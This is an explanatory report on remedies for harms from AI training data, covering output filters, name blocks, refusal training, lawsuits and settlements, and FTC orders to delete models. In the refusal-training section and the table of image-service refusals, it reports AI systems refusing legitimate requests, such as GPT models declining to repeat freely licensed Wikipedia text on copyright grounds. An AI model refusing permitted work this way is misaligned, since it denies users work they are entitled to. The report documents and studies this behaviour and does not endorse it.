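GitHub now says that Copilot compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match. Depending on the customer's settings, Copilot either discards a matching suggestion or shows it with a link to the original and the name of any licence it finds. GitHub also says that some Copilot products do not support blocking.

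The programmer who wrote the original code has little control over whether it is blocked or shown with a link, because the customer chooses the setting. The link may help her more than a block would if she mainly wants credit under her licence. But if she wants her code to stop appearing, she depends on customers to turn blocking on.

GitHub refreshes the index every few months, and the new version may omit code that its owner has deleted. A programmer who deletes her repository in protest after the model has been trained on it could therefore lose the filter's protection, even though the model may still be able to reproduce her code.

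### Matching pictures and music

Two pictures can look almost identical without having a single pixel in common, so image filters measure similarity. A program converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that pictures with similar content get similar lists. The filter can then compare an output, a, with a protected picture, b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

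The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the bottom line corrects for the arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point in exactly the same direction. The developer blocks any output that scores above a chosen threshold.

If the threshold is low, a filter for the photographer's pier might also block other people's pictures of wrecked piers, but if it is high, the filter might miss a copy that the model has cropped or recoloured. For music, software can reduce a recording to a fingerprint of its sound and search for close matches, but it may miss a new performance of the same song because the fingerprint may be very different.

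Stable Diffusion 3.5 can run with a checker that compares each output with a list of unsafe concepts, mostly sexual ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *OVERT* that the checker often failed to identify harmful images, partly because its list was narrow. A filter for one particular photograph might therefore do better.

Another approach is to ask a model that can interpret images whether a picture contains something protected. Hoag and colleagues tested 14 such models on 14,809 pictures, some of which showed well-known characters, celebrities or logos. The best model was right 67.7% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 54% of the time. The models had to recognise any of a vast number of subjects without being told what to look for, which is harder than checking for one known file. But the subjects were mostly famous, and a model is far less likely to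 recognise a little-known photographer's work.

### Blocking names

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot broke off any conversation that mentioned the name David Mayer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect and attributed the behavior to a hard-coded filter on the output.

One of the names OpenAI blocked was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed misconduct by others. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI met his 28-day deadline by agreeing to filter out the false statements. According to Ars Technica, this may have been the first name block.

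Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor on the list, said he had not asked for a block. Jonathan Turley, another law professor, had written about a sexual harassment allegation that ChatGPT invented about him, but he said OpenAI never contacted him. He complained in The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) of being "effectively erased". The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but also kept it from mentioning his books or his job.

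Name blocks also affect everyone who shares the name. When ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, for example, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used it to sort a class list, according to Ars Technica. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block about a week after users began discussing it.

The New York Times reported that David Mayer, a theatre professor, had trouble with travel and bank payments in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. Nobody has shown a connection with ChatGPT's block on the name, but both cases illustrate that a name is a poor way to identify a person.

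A more precise filter would block one fact about a person and allow the rest. OpenAI has said it can't always do this. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes a complaint by a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said it could not block the date without blocking everything about him. PPC Land reports that the CNIL prefers general rules against revealing personal data over blacklists of people who have exercised their rights.

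### Refusal training

Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests by showing it examples of requests and suitable refusals. This looks like output filtering to the user, but strictly speaking it isn't, because it changes the model's weights. The training aims to make the model less likely to produce what it learned from somebody's data, not to remove that information.

Learned refusals can be poorly targeted. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT models to repeat passages from Wikipedia, whose licence lets anyone reuse the text. The models sometimes refused on copyright grounds.

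A developer can instead give the model a standing instruction not to copy, which requires no training. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, such an instruction did not shorten the longest copied run, which stayed at 542 characters on the first set of news articles and rose from 314 to 575 on the second.

### Filters added after legal threats

The most detailed public agreement on filters came from a lawsuit. In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had infringed copyright in their song lyrics. They later asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. The two sides settled part of that request, and a federal judge in California signed their agreement on 2 January 2025.

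The *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to keep its existing "guardrails" and apply guardrails consistent with them to the text input and output of new models and products. Anthropic may change the guardrails if they don't become materially less effective. If the music publishers in the case find that the guardrails fail to block lyrics, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can still go back to the court.

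The agreement gives the publishers much more than a complaint form gives an ordinary user, because a court can enforce it. But the order sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify how the filters should work. It also doesn't resolve the publishers' other request, that Anthropic stop using unauthorised copies of their lyrics to train future models. Universal said that the agreement effectively acknowledged the merits of the publishers' claims about Claude's outputs, according to Music Business Worldwide. The order includes a statement that nothing in it is an admission of liability.

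Getty Images abandoned one claim in its London lawsuit against Stability AI after Stability used a filter to block certain prompts in Stable Diffusion. Getty had said these prompts produced the images it presented as examples of infringing output. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty accepted that the block had "substantially achieved" the relief it could have won on that claim.

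Video services have faced similar pressure. In February 2026, Disney and Paramount sent letters accusing ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, of copyright infringement through its video generator, Seedance 2.0. Euronews (2026) reported that ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards but gave no details. The following month, ByteDance announced blocks on generating video from pictures or clips of real faces. It also said that its editing app CapCut would block unauthorised copyrighted characters, according to The Next Web (2026).

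Six Hollywood studios had demanded that ByteDance block users from generating the studios' material and stop training on it. The new safeguards address the first demand. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the dispute as unresolved and said it was unclear whether the safeguards covered videos people make through other companies' services.

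### How often filters fail or block too much

Hoag and colleagues, at Sony, ran the broadest recent test of image services. In March 2026, they gave 14 image models 1,809 requests concerning 201 celebrities, fictional characters and logos. Some requests named the subject, and others only described it.

All 11 commercial models refused some requests. Stability AI's models refused about 1%, while Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50%. Most of the 14 models produced a recognisable celebrity, character or logo in response to 30–45% of requests.

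The results depended heavily on whether the request named its subject. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of requests that did, and most of those they accepted were for logos. When the request only described the subject, refusals averaged 7–8% across all the models, and 27–28% of requests produced a recognisable result. This suggests that many services rely heavily on recognising names, which would do little for the photographer, whose name few users would type.

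These figures are rough because the researchers classified the results with the 67.7%-accurate detector, which tended to report protected subjects that weren't there. A recognisable character also isn't necessarily an infringement, and a celebrity's absence doesn't show that a filter worked. In a small set of examples, the models refused only 7 of 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig, but produced a recognisable likeness for just 19 of the other 49. They refused 15 of 56 requests for Wonder Woman and showed her in 40 of the other 41 cases.

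Stricter filters also tend to block more legitimate requests. Cheng and colleagues wrote pairs of requests, one harmless and one harmful, and tried them on several older image services. The table gives their results for requests involving copyright.

| Service | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 47% | 72% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's interface for developers | 5.5% | 34.5% |
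| Google's Imagen 3 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 3% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.5% | 0% |

None of the services did well on both measures. Ordinary users would see fewer wrong refusals than this, because the researchers chose harmless requests that looked risky. Some of the refusals in the first column may have been correct, because for four of the five services, the AI models that judged the results found harmful content in responses to between 16% and 25% of the supposedly harmless copyright requests.

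### What a filter does for the person who objected

Filters are the quickest remedy for harm that comes from an output. Hood got a promise of one within 28 days, while someone waiting for a retrained model could easily wait more than a year. Developers can correct a faulty filter quickly, as OpenAI did with its David Mayer filter. They can remove a working filter just as easily, so the clause in the Concord agreement against weakening the guardrails is valuable.

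A similarity filter would help the photographer only a little. It could catch near-copies of her pier photograph, but not imitations of her style. If she objects to the company training a model on her work at all, the filter doesn't help, because the model still uses what it learned from it.

A filter may not change the developer's legal position on the weights either. US law defines a copy partly by whether people can perceive the work with the aid of a machine. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that if somebody could recover a work from the weights, the weights meet that definition, even when a filter hides the work from ordinary users.

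Filters also require the developer to keep a record of what to block. This hardly matters for published lyrics, and a Bloom filter avoids storing the text in readable form. It is more of a problem for someone who wanted the company to forget her, because the company has to keep her name on a list to block it, and the list reveals that she complained. When ChatGPT's blocked names became public, journalists immediately began investigating what those people had in common.

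The protection usually covers a particular product, and the same model may be available elsewhere without it. The names that stopped ChatGPT had no effect in OpenAI's separate interface for developers. Hoag and colleagues also ran three open-weight models on their own computers, and none refused any requests.

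## Orders to delete the model

A model deletion order requires a developer to destroy a model because the developer unlawfully obtained or used some of the training data. Since the developer deletes all the weights, nobody has to find a particular person's data in them or separate out what the model learned from it.

Deleting a model can also protect people whose data the developer never had, because it stops the model from being used to make guesses about them. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that a model trained on private data can still infer strangers' health or political beliefs after the developer has erased the dataset.

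The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, pioneered the remedy in 2019 and had used it in at least ten cases by January 2025. None involved a large general-purpose generative model.

### From complaint to sworn statement

Most companies agree to these orders in a settlement. One example is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever.

According to the FTC, Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. But it turned the feature on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and they could not turn it off. It also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, which was in effect a late opt-out, but kept the photos indefinitely. The company used its users' photos, together with public datasets, to train face recognition models for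 the app and for business customers.

FTC staff investigated Everalbum, drafted a complaint and negotiated a settlement. In the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC announced the agreement in January 2021, invited public comments for 30 days and made the order final in May.

Everalbum then had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete its "Affected Work Product", meaning any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. By the same deadline, it had to delete the lists of numbers representing individual users' faces, unless those users expressly agreed to let it create them. It had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement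 sworn under penalty of perjury.

The order let Everalbum keep anything it had a legal duty to preserve, including evidence in a pending lawsuit. Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and confirm the deletion once the duty ended. A lawsuit over the same photos could therefore have delayed deletion of the models.

The FTC's order against Everalbum lasts at least 20 years. The company had to file a compliance report after the first year, and the FTC can demand further reports and documents, interview staff who agree, or pose as a customer. If Everalbum breaks the order, it may have to pay civil penalties.

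The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, from November 2019, uses the same phrase, requiring the company to destroy everything, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data it had collected. Taken literally, the phrase would require a company to delete a whole model because of one unlawful photograph among a billion lawful ones, which critics consider disproportionate.

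### The FTC's authority

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can issue its own cease-and-desist order against a company that breaks this rule, as it did with Everalbum, or it can ask a federal court for a permanent injunction under Section 13(b). Some deletion cases also rely on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children online.

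None of these laws mentions deleting models. In the Cambridge Analytica case, Commissioner Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* cited Supreme Court decisions that let the FTC write orders broad enough to prevent similar violations.

In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not authorise the FTC to obtain money awards for past conduct, such as restitution or disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up its gains. The section still allows forward-looking orders that don't involve money. Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion is such an order because it prevents future use of the model, so the ruling should not affect it.

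Officials have made that argument a little harder by calling the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement". Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", which sounds like a penalty for past conduct. But deleting a model doesn't transfer money to anyone. The ruling also covers only Section 13(b), whereas the FTC issued the Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica orders in its own proceedings.

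No court has decided whether the FTC has the power to order a company to delete a model. Judges have signed some of these orders, but only after the companies had agreed to them. Cambridge Analytica didn't respond to the FTC's complaint, so the FTC treated the allegations as true and ruled against it by default. The law firm Mintz (2024) incorrectly describes that order as a settlement. A company with a valuable model could bring the first real test of the remedy by refusing to settle.

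Deletion orders give the FTC a remedy for first violations of Section 5, for which it generally can't fine a company. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, Everalbum owed no money unless it later broke the order.

These powers would probably give the photographer little help, because a developer that copied her website without dealing with her has probably not deceived her. A chatbot user would have a stronger complaint if the company promised not to train on her conversations and then did.

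### Cases from 2019 to 2025

Cambridge Analytica profiled voters for political campaigns. In 2014, it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, on an app that paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and share their Facebook data. According to Phillips, half of the participants at first refused to share their data. The company and Kogan then promised that the app would not download names or other identifiable information, but it still collected each participant's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile.

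About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app. Kogan trained an algorithm on their survey answers to predict personality from the Facebook pages a person had liked. The app also collected data on 50 million to 65 million of their friends, so he could score them even though they had never seen the survey. The FTC ordered the company to destroy the data and everything derived from it within ten days of the order taking effect, and to swear within 30 days that it had done so.

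Less than three months before that order, the FTC fined Google, a much larger company, for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but did not require it to delete the algorithms it had trained on the data. Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not take away the value that YouTube's predictive algorithm had gained from "ill-gotten data". He later called the Everalbum order "an important course correction".

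The table summarises the main deletion cases. The companies also had to delete the data itself.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | Which models had to go |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting identifiable Facebook data after promising not to | Any algorithms or equations derived from the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos it had promised to delete | Any developed with users' biometric information |
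| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting children's information unlawfully through a weight-loss app | Any developed with that information |
| Ring, 2023 | Mishandling recordings from customers' home cameras | Any developed by reviewing and labelling the recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collecting information unlawfully from children who used its education service | Any developed with that information |
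| Rite Aid, 2023 | Using face recognition that wrongly identified shoppers as criminals | Any derived from shoppers' photos and videos |
| Avast, 2024 | Selling browsing data after claiming that its products would block tracking | Any based on the browsing data |

The exception in the Ring order could matter a great deal. Deleting a file of weights is always feasible, but a company might argue that it can't remove a model built into thousands of devices, or that it can't tell which of its models were trained on the recordings.

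The Rite Aid order went further than most because it also required the pharmacy chain to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. Rite Aid had no direct control over whether the third parties complied.

The FTC used similar wording against the location data company X-Mode in 2024, and against two others, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, in January 2025. But it did not demand model deletion every time it could have. In 2023, it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, using them to train voice recognition, and deceiving parents about deleting them. Amazon kept its existing models. The order gave parents only prospective exclusion, barring Amazon from creating or improving models with recordings it was required to delete.

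### OkCupid and Clarifai

A 2026 case ended with a company deleting its models, although the order did not require it. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the head of the AI company Clarifai emailed a founder of the dating service OkCupid in September 2014 to ask for large sets of photos. OkCupid's founders had all invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, and the two companies had no formal agreement on how it could use the data.

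OkCupid's privacy policy said the company would inform users and let them opt out before it shared their information with an unrelated company such as Clarifai, but OkCupid did neither. After *The New York Times* reported on the photos in 2019, users asked OkCupid what had happened, and it told them that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false. Users could not have refused in time, because OkCupid hid the transfer from them.

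The FTC filed its complaint and an agreed order on 30 March 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal information or what their privacy controls do. They must also keep records and report to the FTC. The order doesn't require them to pay anything or delete any photos or models. Clarifai is not a party to it.

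Clarifai nevertheless deleted the photos. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April. Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

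Clarifai deleted the models more than eleven years after OkCupid handed over the photos. It did not say how long it had used them. If it had replaced them years earlier, it lost almost nothing by deleting them. It is also not known whether other models derived from them survive elsewhere. Because the order doesn't bind Clarifai, the FTC can't use it to check the company's statements or stop the company from training on similar data again.

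### The present Commission

The FTC now seems less willing to demand deletion. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026) note in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

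Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* says the case was the first privacy action under Section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chair, and that the order, unlike many earlier orders, doesn't require a privacy programme. The FTC approved the complaint and settlement by two votes to none.

Christopher Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, has suggested that some privacy cases may be harder to bring. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) said privacy is "often a secondary characteristic" of a product, so a company's statements about it may be less likely to affect what people buy. A false statement is deceptive under Section 5 only if it is likely to affect people's choices. If the FTC decides that a broken promise about training data did not matter to customers, it has no deception case and so no basis for an order. Mufarrige also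 said that protecting children's data remains a priority.

He also described promoting American AI as a top priority. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI service could generate product reviews. That order did not concern unlawful training data, but the FTC could set aside other orders too. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan requires the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Reopening an old deletion order would not restore a model the company had already destroyed, but it could lift restrictions that still apply.

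The law has not changed, so a later Commission could again order companies to delete models, including models being trained today.

### Other regulators and private lawsuits

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model built with data from customers of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment app. The model produced scores for Apple that estimated whether customers would have enough money to cover their purchases. Kakao Pay had passed on the data without proper consent, including data about customers who did not use the app to pay Apple.

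The Korean case resembles the OkCupid case, in which a company also gave its users' data to another company that built a model. But the Korean regulator addressed its deletion order to the company that held the model, which gave it a way to enforce the deletion. The FTC had no such way, because its order covered only the companies responsible for releasing the data.

European data protection authorities can also order a developer to erase a model where this is proportionate, according to the EDPB's opinion.

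In the United States, others besides the FTC have asked courts for deletion. Texas requested it in a lawsuit accusing Meta of breaking the state's biometric privacy law. *The New York Times* wants a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models and training sets that incorporate its articles. The newspaper relies on a section of the Copyright Act that lets courts order the destruction of unlawful copies and of items used to reproduce them. A model that can output a *Times* article nearly word for word might count as such an item. The section doesn't require destruction, so a judge would still have to weigh the consequences.

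This route suits the photographer better than the FTC's, because she could bring the case herself and would not need to show that anyone had deceived her. But she would first have to prove infringement, and a developer with a successful fair use defense would keep its model.

### What deletion achieved

The Cambridge Analytica order came too late to have much effect on the company, which had filed for bankruptcy eighteen months earlier. Separate settlements with Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, probably mattered more. The two men also had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, which they, unlike the company, could have used in a new business.

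Everalbum survived the order as a company. It closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the FTC announced the settlement, and renamed itself Paravision a year later. In May 2022, Paravision told the FTC that it had deleted everything the order covered. It also said that it had trained the face recognition technology it was selling on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers contractually required to obtain consent, and not on data from Ever or any other consumer product. The company added that its technology ranked among the best in the world in the US government's face recognition tests.

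This outcome was arguably a success, because former Ever users no longer had their faces in the company's models, and the company later obtained data in better ways. But it also suggests that deletion did little lasting damage to the business. Paravision could find other pictures of faces, and it kept its engineers and whatever they had learned from building the first models.

The other cases are harder to judge because the FTC's complaints contain little detail about the models. Wilf-Townsend thinks the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum models were fairly specialised and depended heavily on the unlawful data. In such cases, deletion takes away something the company could not have built as it did without breaking the law. At Rite Aid, deletion also addressed the harm directly, because the face recognition system had led to false accusations against shoppers. Deleting only the photos might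 have left the company with a tool that could go on misidentifying people.

The developer of a leading chatbot would probably lose less from an order to delete its model than it appears. Such models become outdated within a year or two, but the FTC took almost seven years after the 2019 newspaper report to settle with OkCupid. By the time an order arrived, the developer might already have withdrawn the model and replaced it several times.

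A deletion order would then have to reach the successor models to have much effect. The Cambridge Analytica order covers work product that "originated" even partly from the data, which could plausibly include a successor trained on the old model's outputs. The Everalbum order covers models developed "using" biometric information from Ever's users. A company in Everalbum's position could argue that synthetic faces generated by the old model are not its users' faces. No court has decided how far either wording extends.

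### Checking that a model is gone

Copying a model's weights takes no longer than copying any other large file. A company may have backups, older versions, copies on employees' computers and copies it has supplied to customers. The FTC can confirm that a product is off the market, but it can't search every place where the weights might still be.

Private assurances had already failed in the Cambridge Analytica case. After news reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the Facebook data. Kogan and SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, certified that they had deleted the data the app collected. According to Phillips, other people or organisations still had the data or models based on it by the time of the FTC's case. The certificates may have been false, or the data may have spread beyond those who signed them. To address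 the second possibility, the FTC required Cambridge Analytica to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it.

A sworn statement to a regulator is more credible than a promise to Facebook because lying can lead to prosecution, but it still comes from a company with an interest in keeping the model. The public version of Paravision's compliance report describes where its new training data came from, but the attached exhibit contains only signed forms acknowledging receipt of the order, not training records or an outside audit. Paravision says it sent its deletion statements to the FTC separately.

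As a stronger check, the FTC could require an independent auditor to inspect storage systems, access logs and the records of the training run that produced the replacement. The auditor could also compare the old and new weights before the company destroys the old ones, since close similarity would suggest that the company had started from the old model. The company would have to keep the old model a little longer, under supervision.

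Testing only the replacement model's outputs would be a much weaker check. A company could secretly reuse the photographer's 299 ordinary pictures, and she would have little chance of detecting it from those outputs.

### Copies that an order can't reach

The FTC's orders bind the company, its officers and employees, and others who know about the order and act in concert with them, but not a stranger who downloaded the model for his own use. This hardly mattered for Everalbum, which sold its technology to businesses, but it would severely limit the effect of an order against the developer of an open-weight model.

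Suppose the developer in the photographer's case released its image generator as an open-weight model, and a court later ordered it to destroy the model. The developer could remove the download page, delete its own copies and truthfully swear that it had complied. Someone who had already downloaded the weights could still generate her pier picture. If the developer had allowed anonymous downloads, it couldn't give the court a list of recipients like the one the FTC demanded from Cambridge Analytica.

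An order could still make the model less common. Websites that host copies might remove them voluntarily, and businesses might stop using a model that a court had found unlawful, especially in Europe, where they could hardly claim they didn't know this. Private users face much less risk of enforcement, and a regulator would have to find them one at a time.

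## When deleting a whole model is proportionate

Most of the companies that the FTC ordered to delete models had built specialised tools, and much of those tools' value probably came from the unlawful data. By contrast, any one person's data is a tiny part of the training data for a general-purpose language or image model. Deleting such a model over one person's data could harm the developer and its customers far more than the data benefited the developer.

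### The argument from disgorgement

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that deletion orders can be grossly disproportionate. The argument has four premises:

1. The FTC officials who introduced model deletion defended it as a kind of disgorgement.
2. Disgorgement takes only the net profit that the wrong produced. The claimant has to give evidence for at least a rough estimate of that profit, and courts leave out profits too remotely connected with the wrong.
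3. Deletion orders cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data, however little that part contributed. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule.
4. Developers train general models on so much data that the unlawful part may contribute almost nothing.

A deletion order can therefore destroy a whole model even when disgorgement would take almost nothing from its developer. Shakespeare's complete works, for example, come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, a GPT-4 trained without them might be worse at imitating a sonnet, but it would write code and translate documents about as well.

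Wilf-Townsend worries more about private lawsuits than about regulators, who can choose not to ask for deletion. If OpenAI could lose its models over one unlawfully used 500-word blog post, the blogger could demand a settlement based on the models' value to OpenAI rather than on any harm the blogger suffered. Companies might then decide that such models are not worth building.

The first premise can be challenged because deletion can also prevent future harm, as Wilf-Townsend himself argues, and an order made for that purpose need not match a past gain. But this doesn't justify the "no bad bytes" rule, which doesn't depend on future harm either. It would require destroying a model even if the model could not reproduce a single sentence of the blog post.

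### What 0.1% of the data is worth

Suppose a model is worth $1 billion and unlawfully used text makes up 0.1% of its training data. That text's proportional share of the value is $1 million, so deleting the whole model would cost the developer 1,000 times as much.

A penalty larger than the gain can make sense if many violators escape. If a violator gains $1 million and regulators catch one violator in ten, a $10 million penalty cancels the expected profit. A loss of $1 billion would be the right deterrent only if regulators caught one in a thousand.

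However, deletion might cost the developer less than the full $1 billion. If the developer can retrain the model without the contested text for $100 million, it loses that sum plus whatever it would have earned in the meantime. That is still at least 100 times the proportional share. A small developer that couldn't afford to retrain might lose its whole business.

The $1 million figure is no more reliable. It may be too high, because it includes value that came from the developer's engineers and computers. Other sources may also have supplied the same information, as probably happened when Fan and colleagues removed news publishers from a training dataset.

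The figure may instead be too low, because some data is unusually useful. Suppose the 0.1% consists of clinical records, and hospitals buy the model for what it learned from them. If the model would be worth only $900 million without them, the records account for $100 million of its value, a hundred times their proportional share.

Comparing the model's value with and without some data fails to measure that data's contribution when sources overlap. Suppose two archives contain the same facts, and training on either or both makes the model worth $10 million more. Removing just one archive doesn't change the model's value, so each appears to contribute nothing.

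Wilf-Townsend cites research on the Shapley value, a method from game theory that avoids this problem. It averages a dataset's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the datasets. A adds $10 million if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average is $5 million, and so is B's. An exact calculation requires valuing a separate model trained on each possible combination of datasets. Even 20 datasets have 2^20 combinations, just over a million, so nobody could do this for a large model, and researchers have to approximate.

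Wilf-Townsend thinks a rough estimate will often be enough. A court can be confident that one John Irving novel accounts for little of GPT-4's value, and that Cambridge Analytica's models depended on the Facebook data. The difficult cases lie between these, such as a general model fine-tuned on a small, specialised and unlawful dataset.

### Replies in favour of deletion

Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that valuing the data could undo one of deletion's central benefits. A regulator can order deletion without putting a price on anything, whereas to set a fine it has to estimate the harm and work out what sum would deter a large, profitable company.

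A fine also doesn't stop a company from using its model, and Wilf-Townsend accepts that the company will probably pay and keep using it if it is still profitable. The fine would not help the insurance claimant in the CNIL's example, who needs the model to stop revealing his settlement. His case is a good reason to order the company to do something about the model, but not necessarily to delete it, since an output filter might be enough.

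Supporters of deletion can also argue that a court shouldn't treat the losses of a defendant that broke the law like those of an innocent party. Wilf-Townsend agrees up to a point, and would allow an otherwise excessive order against a developer that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law. He cites the FTC's allegation that Amazon discovered several times over the years that it was failing to delete Alexa app location data when customers asked, and each time failed to fix the problem. A developer that made careful checks and relied on a supplier's false assurances would deserve more leniency. So might one that acted in good faith while the law was unsettled.

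A third reply is that small harms add up. Suppose 1,000 writers each own 0.1% of a model's training text, and the developer used all of it unlawfully. A court that considered each claim separately could refuse deletion every time because each writer's share is so small. A developer that assesses 10,000 opt-outs one by one makes the same mistake of ignoring their combined effect.

Wilf-Townsend recognises this problem and recommends class actions, in which many people sue together. A court should then compare the value of the model with the contribution of all the unlawful data, not just one claimant's. Class actions work best when everyone's claim rests on the same facts, so they would work less well if some of the writers had licensed their text and others had blocked the developer's crawler.

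### The injunction test

An order to delete a model is a permanent injunction, a lasting court order to do something or stop doing it. The leading US case on when to grant one is *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), in which a jury found that eBay had infringed MercExchange's patent for online sales. The trial court refused an injunction, mainly because MercExchange was willing to license the patent and did not use it commercially. The appeals court held that an injunction should follow infringement except in unusual cases.

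The Supreme Court rejected both rules. A claimant must show that:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money would not be adequate compensation;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
- the order would not harm the public interest.

The Court noted that it had also refused to make injunctions automatic in copyright cases. According to Wilf-Townsend, the FTC has an easier task than a private claimant because it doesn't have to prove irreparable injury.

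Seven of the justices signed one of two separate opinions, which offer some support to each side in an AI case. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three of them, observed that courts had historically granted injunctions in most patent cases. He found this unsurprising because money does little to protect an owner when someone uses an invention against the owner's wishes. A photographer who would have refused AI training at any price could make a similar argument. Justice Kennedy, writing for four, was concerned about patent owners who threaten an injunction over a small component of a product to gain "undue leverage in negotiations". He wrote that money may well be enough in such cases. A developer would probably cite his opinion against someone who owned 0.1% of its training data.

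### Destruction under the Copyright Act

*The New York Times* relies on Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act in its case against OpenAI (*Remedies for infringement*, 2024). The section covers unlawful copies and the printing plates, film negatives and "other articles" that can be used to reproduce them.

A model could count as an unlawful copy if its weights contain the work, or as one of the other articles if it can output the work. If it does neither, Section 503(b) may not apply, even if copying the work for training infringed copyright. Samuelson noted in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (February 2024) that courts had so far declined to treat a product as infringing merely because an earlier step in making it infringed copyright. Unless that changes, the section is narrower than the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording. The photographer could plausibly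 invoke it over her picture of the pier, which the model may have memorised, but probably not over the other 299.

Under the previous law, courts could order infringing articles to be given up for destruction. According to the House of Representatives report on the current section, a court can now also have them sold, delivered to the claimant or dealt with in another way that avoids "needless waste". Delivery makes sense for a box of pirated records, but the photographer would have little right to a model trained on millions of other people's pictures.

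### Buildings over the boundary and other people's timber

Wilf-Townsend draws on two older areas of property law in which something valuable contains a little of somebody else's property. In the first, a landowner's building extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. The neighbour can normally have the encroaching part removed, but courts usually refuse if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and the builder did not know about the boundary. The builder may then have to buy the strip.

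The second area, called accession, concerns movable goods. If someone mistakes another person's timber for their own and makes furniture from it, a court will often let them keep the furniture and pay only for the timber. Courts are far more willing to give the timber's owner the finished goods if the maker knew the timber was someone else's.

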